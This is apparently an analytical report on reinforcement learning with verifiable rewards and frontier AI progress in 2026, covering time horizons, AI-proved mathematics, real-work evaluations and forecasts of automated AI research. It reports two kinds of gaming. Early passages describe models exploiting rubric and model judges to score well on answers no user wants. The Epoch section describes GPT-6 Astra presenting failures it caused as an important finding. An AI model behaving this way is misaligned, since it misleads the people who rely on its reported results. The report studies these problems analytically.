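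For mathematical proofs, the evidence favours the first view, because mathematicians as well as a model graded DeepSeek's competition proofs. Office work is easier than either view suggests, because a program can often check part of it. For a sales presentation, a program can compare the figures with the source data and leave only the clarity of the slides to a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

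The second view has better evidence in creative writing and general conversation. Liu and colleagues' models got excellent scores for answers that no user would want, and reading the answers was the only reliable way to discover this.

Medicine and science are in between. A stronger judge greatly reduced the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, so paying for a better judge would partly fix that weakness. The rising HealthBench score is limited evidence of better answers, because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria also rewards an answer for including something. A model that learned to write long, complete and less accurate answers could score well on both the training rubric and HealthBench. The judges without a rubric may also have been wrong to prefer the untrained model, since they are language models too.

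Physicians could settle this by comparing answers from before and after training, without using a rubric or knowing which answers are which. The model judges chose the untrained answers 78 to 22, and 100 pairs would be enough to detect a gap that large, because the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

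## What frontier models gained on checkable work and on work that needs judgement

Outsiders usually can't tell what made a new model better than the last one, because a release combines better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for one of the strongest models of 2026, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research together. Released models are therefore only indirect evidence about RLVR, although they have had far more training and been tried on far harder tasks than the models in any controlled experiment.

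The causes also depend on each other, as these invented pass rates show.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning alone adds 10 points and longer reasoning alone adds 5, but together they add 40. The extra 25 points appear only when a model has both, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two. Much of the real gain may also come from the combination. In Ord's comparison of two Claude Sonnet models, training mattered mostly because it let the newer model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

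Outsiders can sometimes at least rule out one cause of a model's progress. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, better pretraining can't explain the progress between them, though longer reasoning and better tools still could. Better pretraining also can't explain the difference between Cognition's before-and-after scores, because the company started from finished Kimi models.

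AI's help with research also makes it harder to tell how much of the recent improvement came from RLVR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing research work. RLVR may have contributed indirectly by helping to make the models good at coding, but faster research improves every stage of training.

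### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: Epoch's general index of AI capabilities; METR's time horizon (the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time); an index based on several mathematics benchmarks; and one based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

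Epoch AI tested eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so for that measure a straight line means a constant doubling time, and a line three times as steep means the horizon doubles in a third of the time. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

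The speed-up began at about the time developers started using RLVR heavily, but in the same few months they also began to use more compute for inference and to let models write out long reasoning. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate the effects of these changes. The three measures also aren't independent, since they all draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where developers have worked hardest and a program can easily check the answers.

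WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. A program can score WeirdML, so if this explanation is right, a task has to be checkable and developers also have to train models on similar tasks. That fits the modest transfer between environments in controlled experiments. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

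### Longer tasks with checkable answers

To estimate time horizons, METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. Its usual method fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of ten hours would complete 91% of one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 9% of 100-hour tasks. A model therefore can't reliably complete tasks as long as its horizon, which measures the time a person would take rather than the time the model spends working.

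*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, has the latest figures. The time horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures come from different sets of tasks; on their own, they would imply a doubling time of a little over four months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

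The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact, even when only a few people tried. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a range of 12 to 62 hours for the 27-hour figure. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

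ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks. If METR did, it would have underestimated the length of the hard tasks relative to the easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

Even within checkable work, models improve more in some areas than in others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. The two companies may have trained their models on different tasks, but we can't tell from the scores whether the difference came from those tasks or from pretraining.

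### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence of progress on checkable work is the mathematics of autumn 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. That solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

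Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem computer scientists had worked on since the late 1970s. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, describes it as a warm-up for the most famous question in computer science, whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A program can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only moderately with the size of the table, and the proof shows that no program can do this for the permanent. OpenAI released its own proof soon after Anthropic, and both companies supplied versions for the proof checker Lean.

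To see how unusual this was, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. AI solved some of these problems alone and people solved others with heavy help from AI, so the count measures what people and AI can do together. Epoch AI applies a stricter standard to its own list of open problems, calling one "solved by AI" only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It left out one solution because the human authors said they couldn't sharply separate their reasoning from the model's.

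The amount of search behind these results varies enormously.

| Result | Search |
|---|---|
| Ten open problems, August | About $2,000 worth of tokens in total |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
| 372 open problems, October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute per result, on average |

The first row is OpenAI's estimate of the tokens needed to find the solutions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The Navier–Stokes figures come from Live Science's report *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and are equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years. For the October results, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that a result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math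 Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt.

The cost per result doesn't include the failed attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results. It describes 63% of these as full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. If every problem got the same compute, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, which is still very cheap for problems of this kind. At least one result took much more compute, since OpenAI says its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from the standard procedure.

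A large search can make a weak model look strong if a checker picks out the successes. If each of 10,000 independent agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Taken alone, the Navier–Stokes proof could therefore have come from a huge number of attempts by a model that almost always fails. This explanation fits the October results much less well, because a single agent made progress on about 9% of the problems.

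### What the proofs say about new abilities

Nobody had written these solutions before, so models can do more than reproduce solutions from their training text. Luck is an implausible explanation, because 42% of the October results come with a complete Lean proof, and a model can't produce a long Lean proof by guessing. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A counterexample disproves a conjecture, and a program can sometimes find one by trying many cases. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade.

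Mathematicians have found originality in some of the models' proofs, even where the proofs use known techniques. The 199-page paper on the partial Riemann hypothesis result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in two of the solutions, but he called them "deeply creative" because the two problems had so little in common. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found a completely new construction in OpenAI's proof of it. Human mathematicians also mostly build on known techniques, so if these proofs count as "repeating", a good deal of human research does too.

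According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method behind its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that a model found the central idea, though the model still had to turn that idea into a proof.

The proofs don't refute the narrower claim by Yue and colleagues about what base models can already do. To test that claim, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give the base models the same problems. But in a long proof, a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the chance of completing it. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it in 37% of attempts.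 At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, each success with the less reliable model would cost $2.3 million to $23 million.

The example holds even if RLVR didn't cause the greater reliability. The proofs are strong evidence of what the whole training process can do, but better pretraining could have contributed just as much as RLVR, so they are weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning helped.

### Evaluations, research and charts

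METR's November update also includes tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

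Even so, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A barely acceptable design can still be one that METR would not want to use.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The models do regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and must find the relevant information and use tools themselves. Epoch AI grades the results by hand with the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to the model. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the tests with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

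| Model | Report | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

None of the six models in the November report met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data center. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index but differ by 17 points on real work, so one of them is evidently much better at something the benchmarks don't measure.

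A pass-or-fail check would rarely catch these faults. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information. On research tasks in November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

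The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is another problem for training with model judges, because a judge with this preference would reward the faults that Epoch AI's staff complained about.

A model can score 82% on average without passing any task, because the average rises long before the model meets every criterion on a task. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

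| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In practice the criteria aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that models may have scored their 65% by meeting the easier ones, for instance by suggesting promising research directions without being able to turn them into workable experiments. If so, the remaining points could take longer to gain than the first 65%.

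### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured its agents on tasks its employees assign, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the results a "jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

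If agents complete just under half of such tasks, their time horizon on this work is probably no more than two to four hours, around a tenth of METR's best figure. The models and tasks differ, so the ratio is rough. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap when he requires 80% success instead of 50%. Benchmark scores suggest horizons 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. But Naam converts scores on Epoch's general index into time horizons instead of testing the models on METR's tasks, so any error in the conversion would also distort those multiples.

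The gap only loosely matches the divide between checkable and uncheckable work. A program can test inference code for correct output and speed, yet agents usually failed at complex tasks of this kind. They did well at watching training runs for signs of trouble, which seems to need more judgement. Real work also involves unfamiliar code, unclear instructions and information that nobody wrote down, so the lack of a verifier is only one of several reasons a model might do worse on it.

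### A lasting limit or a lag

One explanation for the weaker results is that the training signal sets a lasting limit. RLVR trains a model on what a verifier can check, so its judgement improves only through transfer from that training or through rewards from model judges, which the model tends to learn to exploit. If so, more reinforcement learning should widen the gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement. Epoch AI's April report gives this some support, warning that progress may not have sped up in subjects without easy checks.

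Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people who expect a lasting limit confuse models being worse at a task with models not improving quickly at it. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. He says tasks are checkable to different degrees, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer, and that gains on checkable tasks also carry over to them. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

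These views differ on how fast models improve on the weaker tasks, not on how good they are today. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in July 2025, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. If both double every four months, the gap is a delay of 21 to 27 months, which is close to Todd's estimate. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, so it was falling further behind.

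Computer use has kept improving since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers can often build verifiers for this work, so the example shows only that a large gap can be temporary when developers can train on the task. It is unclear whether they can do that for research taste or good writing.

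The few results on judgement itself suggest that gains aren't strictly limited to checkable work. METR's evaluation designs went from clearly unacceptable to borderline in a year. If Epoch AI graded both reports in the same way, Fable's score on its tasks rose by 17 points between the October and November reports, and no program had checked that work. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than GPT-6 Astra. Whatever Anthropic did differently, a high benchmark score apparently doesn't guarantee progress on this kind of work.

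There is good reason to believe that models' judgement can improve under current training, but much less reason to believe that it trails their performance on checkable work by a fixed couple of years. Two grades on METR's scale and two rounds at Epoch AI are too few to establish a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

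Progress is hard to measure partly because people have to grade every result by hand and the set of tasks changes as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task made sense because a solved task no longer separates good models from better ones, but it also removed a clear case of progress from the average. A fairer measure of the trend would keep the old tasks, give them to several generations of models, and have graders compare the results without knowing which model or person produced them.

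## Forecasts of further progress

In 2025 and early 2026, several forecasters expected progress to slow once RL compute could no longer grow so fast. At some developers, RL compute seems to have caught up with pretraining compute about when the forecasters expected, but progress on checkable tasks has not slowed.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would reach the level of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ calculations and that the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, roughly 170 times as many. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold a year, while the largest runs were growing about fourfold. The gap would then shrink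 by a factor of 250 a year and close in about 11 months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, and Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might slow too.

The estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its pretraining was probably too high, since by DeepSeek's own figures the number for R1-Zero was under 4%. But reinforcement learning compute was growing so fast that a fivefold error delays the point where it catches up with pretraining by only three or four months. Two months after the forecast, xAI's chart for Grok 4 already showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The largest laboratories haven't disclosed how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year.

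Performance kept rising quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI had allowed for this in its forecast, since better data and algorithms might have caused most of the earlier progress. Its reasoning about compute could therefore be right even though progress didn't slow.

In late 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps before cheap scaling ended. This forecast is harder to score because nobody outside the companies knows how much RL compute went into the models of 2026. The companies may have already made the jumps Ord expected, or better tasks and methods may have produced more improvement per unit of compute.

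In early 2026, another forecaster applied similar reasoning to time horizons, which were then growing about tenfold a year. The forecaster expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to a doubling every seven months, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months (12 / log₂ 10), the same pace that METR found in November, so the slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's trend by late 2026. It could still come in 2027, or it may have begun without showing in the trend yet, because a doubling time fitted to many models changes slowly if only the latest ones fall behind.

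The steady pace also doesn't show that reinforcement learning still improves models as much per unit of compute as it used to. The forecaster had acknowledged that AI tools might speed up research. Time horizons could have kept growing at the same rate if each extra unit of RL compute produced a smaller gain while AI helped researchers find better methods.

### Errors in both directions

Some expectations were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The time horizon's doubling time did fall, from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025, but there were no very large jumps. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development that forecasters published in 2025, also overestimated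 that year's progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on their scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to 75%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

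A single new result can mislead a forecaster as well. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, and in March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. By November, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original prediction. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the agreement may be partly luck. Even so, the 12-hour estimate was a weak reason to abandon the forecast, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

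These records cover progress from all causes. A forecaster can predict the right time horizon for the wrong reason, so a good score is weak evidence that they understood what reinforcement learning contributes.

### A projection from 27 hours

If a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h = h₀ · 2^(t / d)

The table projects one year ahead from METR's figure of 27 hours. It also uses the range of 12 to 62 hours that follows from ErnestScribbler's check for systematic errors in the human times.

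| Horizon in November 2026 | A year later, doubling every 3.6 months | A year later, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 120 hours | 39 hours |
| 27 hours | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| 62 hours | 620 hours | 200 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is almost seven weeks of work, and 89 hours is a little over two. The uncertainty about today's horizon changes the result by a factor of five, while the choice between the two rates changes it by a factor of three. After six months, the two rates would give 86 and 49 hours from the same starting horizon, a difference too small to detect with measurements as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6.

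Increasing a model's time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth through that range is a poor guide to growth at 27 hours. Outside it, difficulty rises roughly steadily, but we can infer little from this about tasks longer than those in the data.

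METR may also struggle to measure a horizon of 270 hours. Someone has to do each task to find out how long it takes, and one attempt would take about seven working weeks. Cotra notes that many of the times for long tasks are already guesses.

Even a correct figure would cover only well-specified tasks that METR scored automatically. Most seven-week projects also require decisions about what to build, which problems to ignore and when to give up on an approach, and it may take months to learn whether those decisions were good. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. METR has graded a little work of this kind but has no reliable doubling time to extrapolate from.

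It isn't clear what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to this ability, and they now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

### More environments or another way of learning

People who expect further progress disagree about where it will come from. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects models to generalise better as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared this with pretraining, where language models generalised poorly until developers trained them on text from across the web instead of narrow collections.

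In transfer experiments, agents trained in more environments did better in unfamiliar ones, which gives this some support. But most of those agents were small, and the benefit of variety may shrink as models get larger. The comparison with pretraining also leaves out the expense of building and checking every environment, whereas the web already existed.

If transfer stays weak, models will improve in one kind of work after another as developers build environments for it. The agents that Xi and colleagues trained fit this view, since they improved far more in the environment they were trained in than in others. Mechanize, which sells environments, took an intermediate position in 2025, arguing that models generalised poorly because developers had trained them in too few environments, and that training in thousands of varied ones would produce general skills.

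Environments for the most common software look affordable. A budget of $1 billion would cover about 1,700 complex products if each cost $300,000 to copy and needed 300 tasks at $1,000 each. That probably includes most of the software office workers use, but not each company's private systems and unwritten habits, which often determine whether work is good enough there.

Patel thinks the main obstacle is that models don't learn on the job. People become useful at a job by learning from their mistakes over months, while a model with fixed weights starts each task with the same abilities. In a December 2025 essay, Patel argued that the trade in training environments is itself a bad sign for progress. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, developers don't need to train them on spreadsheets and browsers in advance, and if they won't, the models are still far from replacing people.

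But developers might pay for such training even if models could learn on the job, because they pay once and every customer gets a model that can already use a spreadsheet. Companies train new employees for the same reason, even though those employees could work out much of the job themselves.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In a September 2025 interview, he argued that language models mostly imitate what people have written, and that an intelligent system should have goals and keep learning from the consequences of its own actions. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in October 2025 that RLVR gives every step of an attempt the same credit, while a person who solves a problem thinks back over which steps helped.

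Methods that assign credit to parts of an attempt partly address Karpathy's objection. Cursor's training on live use is also a simple form of learning on the job, although it changes one model for all users and doesn't teach it how a particular company works. The proofs of autumn 2026 came after these statements and show that models can do original mathematics without learning on the job. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a problem can usually be stated in full, while much of what an employee needs to know isn't written down.

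### AI that speeds up AI research

All these views assume that people do the work of improving the training. If AI does more of that work, better methods and environments could arrive faster. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

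The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's general index. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower because Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier models or may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

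METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning but published no figures for the speed-up at each stage. Those data might show whether RL compute has become more effective, a point on which Epoch AI and Ord disagree.

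The time horizons of public models don't show the same acceleration. They were growing about tenfold a year at the start of 2026 and still were in November. Mowshowitz notes that scores for public models alone would fit a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged growth rate. The faster growth becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Abilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. If compute provides a share c of the growth and doesn't speed up, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

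(2 − c) / (1 − c)

For overall AI progress to double in speed while compute grows at its current rate, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if compute provides a third of the growth, and 3 times as fast if it provides half. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and if the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of the work researchers get done, so they would have to get four to nine times as much done. Because each discovery makes the next one harder, Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

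Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that whether this leads to accelerating progress is a separate question. If a 10% gain in ability speeds up research enough to bring a further gain of 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, each round adds less and the gains add up to 50%. If the first 10% instead leads to 12% and then 14.4%, each round adds more and progress keeps accelerating. Davidson takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Developers have roughly doubled their pace without running short of compute for experiments, which refutes the strictest versions of the worry that compute will limit progress. A shortage could still come later. The agents already use a good deal of compute, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher.

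### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has brought its forecasts forward considerably in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

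METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The group used several forecasting methods. A straight-line projection of the models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, and one based on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Extrapolating from researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the group keeps only the runs of its main model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and all of them extend recent trends. An error in METR's estimate would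 also affect more than one of them.

OpenAI has a slower schedule, aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

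Naam thinks forecasts based on benchmarks are far too fast. On 1 September, benchmark trends implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. Naam also finds that the internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But, as Naam discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI. Four months of data from one company are also a short record for estimating a growth rate.

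### What would count against each forecast

Each forecast depends on an assumption that future results could contradict.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows with RL compute (Epoch AI, Ord) | Gains come mainly from multiplying RL compute | Two more years of 3.6-month doublings while RL compute grows only fourfold a year |
| Horizons return to seven-month doublings | The boost from reinforcement learning is temporary | A rise from 27 to over 200 hours on comparable tasks by late 2027 |
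| Horizons keep growing tenfold a year | Whatever drives the trend continues | A horizon still below 90 hours on those tasks |
| General skills come from varied training (Amodei) | Variety still helps the largest models | No gain in law from adding thousands of environments in other subjects |
| Models improve one kind of work at a time | Little carries over between subjects | Large gains in law without any legal tasks |
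| Models must learn on the job (Patel, Sutton) | Notes and long prompts can't replace lasting changes to the weights | A model with fixed weights that matches experienced staff after reading a company's files |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | The speed-up from AI keeps growing | No further speed-up at Anthropic by mid-2027 |
| Automated researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | Success on defined tasks extends to whole projects | Agents that still fail half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in late 2027 |

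Outsiders can track METR's time horizons themselves if METR keeps some of the same tasks from year to year. They depend on the developers for most of the other tests. For example, only Anthropic can publish how much faster each stage of its training is improving.
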